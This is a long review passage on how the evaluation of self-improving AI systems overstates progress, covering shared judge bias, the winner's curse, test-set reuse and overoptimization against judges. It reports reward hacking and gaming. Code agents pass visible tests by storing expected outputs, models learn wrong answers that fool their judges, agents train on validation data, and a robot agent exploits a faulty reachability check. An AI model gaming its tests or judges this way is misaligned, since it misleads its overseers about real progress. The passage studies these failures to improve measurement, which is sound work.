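The coefficient λ (lambda) measures how much of the development judge's bias the audit grader shares. At 0 it shares none, and at 1 it shares all of it. When a new version replaces an old one, the expected gain in the audit is

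audited gain = true gain + λ × (change in b)

Suppose a new version of a customer-service agent resolves 2 percentage points more requests. It also writes longer and more confident replies, which the development judge mistakes for better service, so b rises by 6 points. The development score goes up by 8 points. The audit reports the following:

| λ | Audited gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 0 points |
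| 0.5 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 1 | 8 points | 6 points |

If the new version were actually 1 point worse, an audit with λ at 0.5 would still report a gain of 2 points.

Even when λ is 1, the audited gain is accurate if b stays the same. Replacing the agent's model is risky because it can change b a lot in one step.

Chen and colleagues point out that using an audit grader from another developer does not guarantee that λ is 0. If the bias is toward long, confident replies, a grader from another company may share it. In one experiment they describe, a system learned to produce wrong answers that its own judge accepted, and judges from other families also accepted many of them. The same model can also have a lower λ when it is used differently. For example, a confident reply has less chance to influence the score when the grader has to look up whether the refund went through.

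λ also depends on which bias is at issue. An audit grader might share the development judge's liking for length but not its misreading of refund policies, so a value measured on one change to the system may not hold for the next.

Measuring λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an executable check or a panel of experts. In the example, if experts find a gain of 2 points while the development judge reports 8 and the audit grader reports 5, the audit grader shares 3 of the development judge's 6 points of bias, and λ is 0.5. Such references are scarce in open-ended domains, where they are needed most. Of the 25 studies of self-improving systems that Chen and colleagues examined in open-ended or mixed domains, one used only human raters for its audit, four used only a model judge, and fifteen combined several kinds of grader. The other five had no audit beyond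 the development tasks.

### One model as agent, evaluator and optimizer

Problems with self-grading appeared early in research agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes ChemCrow, a 2023 system that gave GPT-4 access to chemistry tools. Its developers reported that GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. In early 2025, the developers of Agent Laboratory, which carries out machine-learning projects and writes them up, found that automated reviewers gave its papers much higher scores than human reviewers did. The gap could come from errors the automated reviewers shared with the system, or just from lenient marking.

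*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a single model every role in the improvement loop. Its method, MASS, starts with Qwen3.6-27B. The model writes a plan for dividing a research task among several copies of itself, carries out the plan, compares the result with its best previous one, and revises the plan. It then carries out the best plan 18 times and judges a tournament to rank the results. Fine-tuning on the records of the top runs produces a new model, which takes over all three roles for another cycle.

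Lee and colleagues have a reasonable case for this design, since the model may be the best judge available when work becomes too difficult or too slow for experts to assess. They acknowledge that a model's feedback on itself can reinforce its errors. For the final evaluation, they used two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and did not feed those models' verdicts into the loop.

The outside judges rated the model trained for two cycles above the original in 69.9% of comparisons on three research tasks kept out of training. On MLR-Bench, where agents run machine-learning experiments and write papers, its score from the same two judges rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10. On two coding benchmarks that use executable tests, the pass rate fell, from 37.5% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 62.6% to 61.1% on SWE-bench Verified.

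Shared bias is one possible explanation for this contrast, but the evidence for it is weak. The model trained on research projects, so it may have improved at research without improving at fixing software. Scores also rose slightly on two other benchmarks that check results by running code or comparing predictions with hidden answers, from 28.8% to 31.7% on ScienceAgentBench and from 0.473 to 0.482 on DSBench. Both rises are small enough that they could be chance variation between runs.

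The score on MLR-Bench rose simply because a missing paper scores zero and the system delivered 50 of the 60 papers, up from 31. The average score of the delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88, though the two sets of papers covered different tasks. Finishing more papers is a real improvement, and a script could confirm it by counting files. But it is a narrower improvement than readers might infer from the score, because the judges did not rate the finished papers any higher.

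The 69.9% win rate is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 both wrote the research tasks and judged the results, so the evaluation may reward whatever GPT-5.5 considers good research. The outside judges come from different developers than Qwen, but nobody measured λ.

Lee and colleagues also report that the model became a better evaluator, citing a rise in its agreement with the outside judges from 73% to 93%. The loop did not include those judges' verdicts, so the model could not have copied them directly. But agreement would also rise if the model had come to share more of the judges' errors. Expert labels on the cases where the model changed its verdict would show whether it had become more accurate or had come to share those errors.

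### Alignment tests graded by the developer's own models

AI developers face a similar problem with alignment tests, which check for behavior such as deception or sabotage. They often use their own models to grade these tests and publish the results in a system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks. Using their own models saves time and money and keeps an unreleased model's transcripts inside the company. The developer's latest model may also be one of the most capable models available for grading.

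The grader and the tested model may have learned the same idea of acceptable behavior. If similar training taught both that a vague account of a failed task is honest enough, the grader will pass such accounts, and a new model that gives more of them could appear no less honest than its predecessor.

Developers can reduce this risk by having people read some of the transcripts, using another company's model as a second grader, or inviting outside organizations to run tests. Human readers need a random sample of the transcripts the grader passed as well as those it flagged, because the flagged ones show only its false alarms and not the bad behavior it missed. Outside organizations provide a more independent check if they do their own grading. If they write new scenarios but use the developer's grader, λ does not change.

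## How choosing the best-scoring version inflates the score

A judge whose scores are right on average can still make progress look greater than it is, because its scores contain random error and builders keep the versions that score highest. Some of those versions are better, but others scored high by chance.

Economists call this the winner's curse. Companies bidding for drilling rights each estimate how much oil is in the ground. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company that overestimates the most tends to win and overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 lease sale in Alaska in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

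An agent's score depends partly on luck, because the tasks may happen to suit it and its answers vary from run to run. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that using the same data to choose an option and evaluate it favors options with positive errors, even when the errors average zero.

### Ninety-nine useless changes

Chen and colleagues calculated how much progress a loop would report if none of its changes helped. They call this a null loop. The loop scores the original system and then 99 modified versions, one after another, and adopts a version whenever it scores higher than the current one. All 100 systems are equally good, so their scores differ only because of random errors, which are independent and follow the same distribution.

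The first modified version has a 1/2 chance of beating the original. The second replaces the current system only if its score is the highest of the three so far, which has a probability of 1/3, and the last needs the highest score of all 100. The expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The loop selects the system with the highest score. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51σ above the true value. The original's error is zero on average, so the expected measured gain is 2.51σ.

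Suppose each system has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points, so choosing the best-scoring version raises the score on average from 50% to about 62.5%. About four changes appear to be improvements, or slightly fewer because scores can tie. On new tasks, the final system would still pass 50% on average.

The false gain grows slowly with the number of versions tried, from about 10 points with 25 useless changes to about 16 with 1,000. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so using 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve it.

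The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is rarely true when every version runs on the same tasks. An easy set of tasks raises all the scores without favoring any version. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that only the tasks on which two versions get different results add noise to the comparison. Independent systems with a 50% pass rate would differ on about half the tasks. If any two versions differ on only 10 of the 100, the false gain falls from 12.5 points to about 5.6. If all the versions pass exactly the same tasks, the loop accepts no new version, so there is no false gain.

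Real loops also try harmful changes, and selection hides some of the damage. Suppose a change lowers true performance by 5 points, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 5 points. The loop has a 16% chance of accepting the change. When it does, the measured score rises by about 2.6 points on average, although the system has become 5 points worse.

### How large the inflation is in practice

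Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop adopted the best-scoring one if it beat the current version. All the tasks had answer keys, so no judge's bias could affect the scores. Hu and Tang then tested the resulting instructions on 600 tasks the loop had never used.

When the loop chose between versions using 16 tasks, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the unused tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In one setting, where a small model learned to sort bank customers' questions, the 16-task score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the unused tasks fell by 0.6 points.

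Noise can also make the loop choose worse versions. When the same model classified general questions, accuracy on the unused tasks rose by 13.7 points with 16 selection tasks and by 24.2 points with 256. But on school math problems, the larger set had no clear benefit.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. A loop that starts with a good system therefore has fewer real gains to find and more chances to select a rewrite that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang tested this by giving a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent starting instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the loops initially reported gains of 12.5 points on general questions and 14.1 on banking questions, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

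They found similar inflation inside GEPA, a program that improves prompts by analyzing failures. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA's own score showed a gain of 18.8 points on the banking questions, but the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's developers avoided this mistake in their published results by using separate test sets.

Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably produce better systems over whole runs. Hu and Tang did remove the average bias from the reported gain with a small audit, which scored the original and current versions on 64 unused tasks at a tenth of the cost of a loop with 16 selection tasks. Individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points, so confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred tasks. The experiments tested instructions for fairly small models. Agents acting over many steps may give more variable results, which Hu and Tang expect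 would worsen the winner's curse.

### Reusing a test set

In practice, the agent or developer proposing changes uses earlier results to design the next version, whereas in the null loop no version depends on earlier scores. Researchers call this use of earlier results adaptive reuse. It can fit a system to the peculiarities of a test set even if nobody looks at the answers.

Adaptive reuse of a test set also invalidates the usual statistical corrections. Suppose a builder wants 95% confidence that all of 100 scores are within 5 points of the truth. The formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) shows that about 1,660 tasks are enough if the builder fixes the 100 versions in advance. The guarantee fails once a version depends on earlier results. Using a fresh test set for every version would restore it, but that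 would require about 166,000 tasks in total.

In 2015, Blum and Hardt demonstrated a worst case in which someone submits random answers to a yes-or-no test, keeps the answer sheets that scored above half, and combines them by majority vote. The combined sheet gets a high score but would do no better than chance on a new test. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), such an attack can inflate a score in proportion to the square root of the ratio of submissions to test questions. This inflation grows much faster than in a null loop.

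Two remedies date from the same year. Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which adds random noise to the test results it releases, making it harder to fit a system to them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that, in the worst case, this lets a test set of a given size support roughly the square of the usual number of queries. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, so an unsuccessful submission reveals almost nothing about the test beyond the fact that it failed.

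In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to self-improving systems with a promotion rule called REUSE. It works in three steps:

1. The agent proposing changes can study a separate development set freely. From the evaluation set, it learns only which candidate, if any, the rule promoted.
2. The rule compares each candidate with the current system on the tasks where their results differ. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of these on average, so winning 15 of 20, for example, would have at most a 2% chance.
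3. The rule divides an overall error allowance, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that could arise under every possible history of promotions.

Counting the possible promotion histories accounts for the adaptive part of the problem. If each round has eight candidates and there has been one promotion before round 3, that promotion could have happened in either of two rounds and involved any of eight candidates, so there are 16 possible histories. Within each history, the next candidates are the same regardless of what else the evaluation set contains, so an ordinary statistical test is valid.

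The drawback is that the rule sets a demanding standard late in the search. By round 100, after three promotions, the error allowance for each comparison is about 4 in 10 quadrillion. If a candidate and the current system differ on 10% of 2,000 tasks, the rule can reliably detect only improvements of about 6 points or more.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one classification problem, identifying a type of forest cover. In each of 30 runs, a small language model proposed changes to a machine-learning program over 200 rounds. They called a promotion false if it failed to raise accuracy on 50,000 separate examples. With an evaluation set of 2,000 examples, REUSE made no false promotions, while a search method inspired by Google's AlphaEvolve made 89, or 20.7% of its promotions.

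REUSE did not produce a better final system, though. It gained 7.02 points, while a loop that adopted the best candidate in each round gained 7.04, even with 75 false promotions. That loop overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points, so in this experiment REUSE mainly made the record of individual improvements more trustworthy.

A simpler correction that splits the error allowance equally among all planned comparisons also made no false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary to prevent them. The simpler correction gained only 2.35 points. REUSE probably did better because it allows more error in early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find. REUSE's guarantee covers only the score, so it would not protect against a judge that systematically overrates some outputs.

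### The Mendel Gödel Machine and Athanor

The Mendel Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold by comparing records of earlier attempts. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved the agent using 60 exercises from the Polyglot programming benchmark, and its accuracy on those exercises rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. When they froze the scaffold and tested it on two other benchmarks, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

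The winner's curse is unlikely to explain much of the difference between these gains. If all 24 modified agents created by the search had been equal to the original, and the builder had reported the best score on 60 tasks, the expected false gain would have been about 13 points, not 42. The frozen agent also scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot exercises, which implies similar accuracy on the exercises outside the 60. The harder and different work elsewhere probably explains more of the difference.

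A good development score doesn't always predict good performance on other tasks. The earlier method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison gained 27.1 points on the 60 exercises but lost 3.4 on SWE-bench Pro. They ran few independent searches, so the results could vary considerably between searches.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents train another model. Four Claude agents had 104 hours to improve a small Qwen model on six kinds of task. The agents noticed that their best results tended to be lucky and reran the evaluation on 23 of their best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If first scores were equally likely to be higher or lower than that average, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 times in 1,000.

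The inflation was small, averaging 0.4 points and never exceeding 1.1, whereas the model's score rose by about 50 points during the campaign. Repeated runs on the same tasks remove luck in the model's answers, but they can't show whether the tasks happened to suit the chosen version. Zhou and colleagues therefore also used a second set of tasks that the agents did not know about. On those tasks, the model's score rose from 8.7% to 46.7%.

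### When reuse does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have reused a few public test sets for years, and theory suggests that this could have badly inflated their scores. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested image-recognition models on new pictures collected in almost the same way as the originals. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11% to 14%, but the models' ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the gains had come only from fitting models to the old test, they should have shrunk on the new one, so slightly harder pictures better explain the fall.

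Kaggle's prediction competitions offer a similar check. Entrants see their scores on one test set during the competition, and a second set decides the final ranking. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two sets in about a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One reason is the size of the ImageNet test set, which *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives as 50,000 images. At 75% accuracy, the random choice of test images gives the score a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, compared with 5 points in the 100-task example. The paper also shows that having many possible labels makes overfitting harder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* adds that competing models often make similar predictions, so their errors are correlated and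 luck inflates the best score less.

A stable ranking is less reassuring for a self-improving system. ImageNet researchers had all tuned their models over time, so any inflation may largely have cancelled out in the ranking. A self-improvement loop compares a version chosen through many rounds of selection with the original, which went through none.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested automated loops more directly in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had Claude agents develop models for eight datasets, using the same validation set for up to several hundred attempts. Scores on the validation set stayed close to scores on unused data throughout. The agents did about as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. In most cases, another agent could also match a result from a 32-token description of the method, which suggests that the agents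 had found general strategies rather than memorized details of the validation set.

Those validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and the agents could not open them. Loops that choose a version using 16 or 60 tasks, or let the agent read the tasks it failed, don't meet these conditions. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some agents had trained their models on the validation examples.

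## What happens when a system is optimized against its judge

Testing on enough new tasks removes most of the effect of luck, but not a judge's systematic errors. A judge that overrates a certain kind of bad answer will overrate it on new tasks too, and a system that learns from the judge's verdicts can learn to produce more such answers.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). This can happen to a judge in any of the four ways that *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

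Regressional Goodhart occurs because a judge's score tracks quality imperfectly, so part of any very high score is error. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. The winner's curse is one case of regressional Goodhart.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for extreme ones. A judge may reward long reports because, among the reports people usually write, the longer ones are more thorough. Optimization can then produce reports far longer than these, with pages of padding.

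Causal Goodhart happens when the judge rewards something that accompanies quality without causing it. For example, careful reports tend to cite many sources, but adding citations to a careless report does not make it careful.

In adversarial Goodhart, the system acts to raise its score directly. For example, an agent that can infer what its grader checks might satisfy those checks and leave the rest of the task undone.

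Past a certain point, further optimization can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the judge's errors, meaning how often the judge is wrong by a very large amount. Suppose a judge measures quality perfectly, except that it gives one output in 1,000, at random, an enormous undeserved bonus. If quality follows a bell curve, the top-scoring output of 100 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one. Among 10,000 outputs, about ten have the bonus, and the judge picks the best of those ten, which is on average only about 1.5 standard deviations better than typical, so the larger search gives a worse result.

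### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true performance changes as optimization continues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized language models to score well on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

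To express how far optimization had moved a language model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence. This takes the outputs of the new model and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward R approximately follows one of two curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

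The constant α reflects how much there is to gain early on, and β reflects how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain. With best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, true reward peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

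In best-of-n sampling, the distance d from the original model grows slowly as n increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an upper bound on d of about 1.9 for the best of 100 answers and 2.9 for the best of 10,000.

Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, and that larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point had no measurable benefit at a given distance from that point. They warned that their language models were too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose, so the curves might not hold for models that can.

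Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later extended the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. The curve fit those methods well when GPT-4's verdicts were used to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

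A rise followed by a fall is only one possible pattern. Wahi cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues that also describes steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. The damage depends on whether the judge's errors favor outputs that the system can learn to produce. A uniform bonus for every answer, for example, does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

### A model that trains on its own verdicts

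In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied a language model that judged its own answers. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of a set of grade-school math problems from GSM8K. It then accepted or rejected each answer without an answer key, and training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's final answers to 1,319 unused problems against the correct answers. This check was the anchor, and neither the model nor the judge had access to it.

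Averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%. The share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Written out in words, the earlier formula for a judge's score is

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. Before training, 20.9% of answers were correct, so the formula gives a pass rate of 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the observed rate. Nearly all of the later rise in the pass rate came from wrong answers.

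Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap between the judge's score and the truth:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

The false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. The gap can reach 80 points for a system that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. This bound is simply arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Builders can use it to see where a lenient judge can mislead them most.

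The gap was already 51 points before training and grew to 74, so this judge was poor from the start and became considerably worse under optimization.

To check whether the judge's reward was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the correct answer. The gap changed by less than a point, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. Zhou also had the original, untrained judge mark wrong answers from before and after training on a smaller set of problems. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. They were also shorter on average, with clean steps and faulty arithmetic, so padding does not explain the effect.

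The 20% accuracy was artificially low because Zhou turned off the model's reasoning and had it return only a final answer with a brief trace, to leave room for error. Models that could reason at length got 76% to 88% of problems right, and the gap was only 9 to 12.5 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model was right 89% of the time, and the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy. In one of the high-accuracy runs, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers overall.

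The effect also varied by run. When Zhou used Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose substantially in three of five runs but not in the other two. The effect occurred without training in a coding experiment where a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and kept the one it judged best. Compared with a single attempt, this widened the gap from 20 points to 59, while the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

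### Why a panel of judges did not fix it

Using several judges from different developers did not solve the problem in Zhou's experiment. Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B marked the model's answers, and an answer counted as accepted only if all three approved. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training. After training, it accepted an average of 65% over three runs, and 55% in the run where it did best.

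Shared errors explain part of this. The three judges had false-positive rates of 91%, 57% and 92%. If they had erred independently, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers, or 497, but they actually accepted 581. A panel that accepts 47% of wrong answers would still be useless, so most of the problem was that each judge was too lenient.

Zhou gives a more general argument that pooling verdicts can't solve the problem. The argument assumes that each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Making a wrong answer look more plausible then raises its chance of being accepted under any voting rule where an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Majority vote and unanimity both meet this condition. A panel can lower the false-positive rate at a given moment, but the system can still raise its score by making wrong answers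 look more plausible.

Training against the panel supported this argument. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that wasn't used in training rose from 56% to 85%. But the argument assumes that every judge responds to plausibility, so it doesn't apply to a panel that includes a judge with better evidence, such as one that runs the program.

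### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer when unsure. On a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first and accept the model's only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

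If the judge works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate is therefore at most its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. The actual rate was 71.9%, so the judge was relying on the answer it was shown, despite the instruction. In sample tests, hiding that answer worked almost as well as the commit-first rule. On the full set, it gave a false-positive rate of about 1%, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers. When Zhou used these blind verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

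The setting favors this remedy because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while a handicapped version of the same Qwen model solved about 20%. An agent working at the limit of its ability would not have such a capable judge. In the coding experiment, committing first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that could not solve most of the problems. The remedy also requires an answer that can be compared exactly, which a market report doesn't have.

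Extra computation may also account for some of the improvement. In the Gemma experiment, the blind judge could reason and write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary judge had 256.

### Stronger judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) tested how much judge quality matters. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K problems, using eight judges in 12 pairings. The judges stayed fixed during training and gave only yes-or-no verdicts on whether a solution was correct.

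In all 11 pairings where Wang recorded the judge's acceptance rate on unused problems, that rate rose. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any pairing. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters and started at 33% accuracy. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after training |
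|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers late in training, and the model lost less accuracy. Size was a poor predictor across families, since OLMo-2 7B ended up accepting almost twice as many wrong answers as Qwen2.5 7B. A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before training was a better predictor. Across the 12 pairings, this ability had a correlation of −0.69 with how deeply training fooled the judge.

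Another theory is that how quickly training fools a judge depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the system's. Wang found some evidence against it. The gap in ability was wider between the 0.5B model and its 3B judge than between the 1.5B model and its 7B judge, but training fooled the 3B judge about 3.5 times sooner. But Wang's twelve pairings were too few to rule out the theory, and only one had a judge smaller than the model it graded.

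Wang then repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points on 500 unused problems, so the judges had caused its earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B model gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so it might not have improved much under any reward in such a short training run. But it didn't collapse this time, whereas it had under the weaker judges.

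These judges were small and gave one-word verdicts without reasoning. Today's best models would make far fewer mistakes on grade-school math, but they also judge much harder work, where their initial error rates may be no better than those in the table. Wang's results suggest that those rates are worth measuring before training starts.

### Loops that rewrite prompts and code

An optimization loop can exploit a judge's errors without changing the model's weights. Wahi describes a production system that looked for defects and explained its findings. A prompt change raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system had started using the judge's preferred vocabulary. Its precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

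Tests can mislead a loop in the same way. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often improvements on a visible score carried over to a hidden one. Agents running on three leading models of the time spent 100 steps on each task. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, they rewrote kernels, the small programs that run operations on a graphics chip. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. On ten optimization problems from ALE-Bench, the visible score covered a few test cases, and the hidden score covered the full set.

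The visible score improved but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a hidden gain by 26 percentage points after 10 search steps and by 58 after 100.

The paper counts all such cases as reward hacking, which I think is too broad. If an operation takes 1% of training time, a kernel that runs twice as fast speeds up training by only about 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide. An agent that wrote such a kernel improved the visible score without exploiting a flaw. Some of the visible gains on ALE-Bench may also come from luck on a small set of test cases. The figures are strong evidence that the visible score overstated progress, but weaker evidence of how often agents cheated.

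Zhao and colleagues had the agents review their own work for signs of exploitation. Reviews after a random 15% of steps lowered the kernel figure from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps had no benefit, so the improvement may be due to chance. On ALE-Bench, the figure rose from 44.1% to 64.8% when the agents reviewed their work after every apparent improvement.

In *SpecBench* (2026), a later benchmark from the same team, agents build 30 larger programs, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in ways the specification already requires. All the models scored near the maximum on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores varied widely, but among the worst runs it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

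In one run, the search found a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But it then selected a program that passed 97% of the visible tests, by storing their expected results, and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed when a test combined them.

More thorough visible tests helped on some tasks. On a database task, adding tests of combined features reduced the difference between visible and hidden test scores from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task the difference grew by 25 points. A compiler that Claude had built under human supervision also did worse on hidden tests, passing 83.3% of them compared with 97.8% of the visible ones. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which its development test suite had never covered.

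Stricter acceptance rules can't remove this risk entirely, because a rule that must decide in limited time can examine only part of a program's behavior. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a series of updates in which every step raises the score on the part the rule examines while lowering the true score. The proof shows that such a series is possible but doesn't estimate how likely a real loop is to follow one.

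### A robot that kept passing its tests

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang Jiaming, 2026) describes a loop that ran for 123 rounds over several weeks. Coding agents wrote and revised the software of a simulated kitchen robot, and each change had to pass physical tests in the simulator before the robot used it. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The loop kept accepting changes, but the robot never completed the task.

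Some of this was optimization against a faulty judge. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot so that the object was right at the edge of that sphere. In hundreds of recorded successes, the object was within a millimeter of the edge, and the robot couldn't grasp it. The acceptance tests were also weak. Around two dozen changes passed because they fixed the failures the agent had studied, without having to show any improvement on new scenes.

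But some of the accepted changes were real improvements and still made no difference. The fridge task had about 15 steps, each dependent on the ones before it. If each step works 80% of the time once the robot reaches it, the whole task succeeds 3.5% of the time, and raising one step to 95% only brings that to 4.2%. If one step always fails, improving the others can't make the task succeed. In each of the last 20 rounds, the robot failed to identify the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes, so a better grasping skill that had won on unseen scenes had almost no chance to help.

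The agent could not fix the shelf problem by writing code, because none of the robot's vision models could interpret the word "top". The geometric rules it wrote grew to about 3,000 lines and still failed from new viewpoints. A different kind of vision model answered correctly in all four recorded views that Wang tried, but the loop adopted that kind only after a human suggested it, and the robot's software still never called it.

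People made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests and other parts of the system that the agents could not change, about twice the number of skill changes the loop accepted. When those repairs made the evaluator accurate, the agent sometimes did well. For example, once the evaluator reported that an object was out of view, the agent built a working skill for looking around. This was one long run without a comparison group, so it can't show how much each fault contributed, but it does show that a growing list of changes that passed their tests is poor evidence of progress on the task the tests were meant to serve.

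### Selecting agents on a hidden grade

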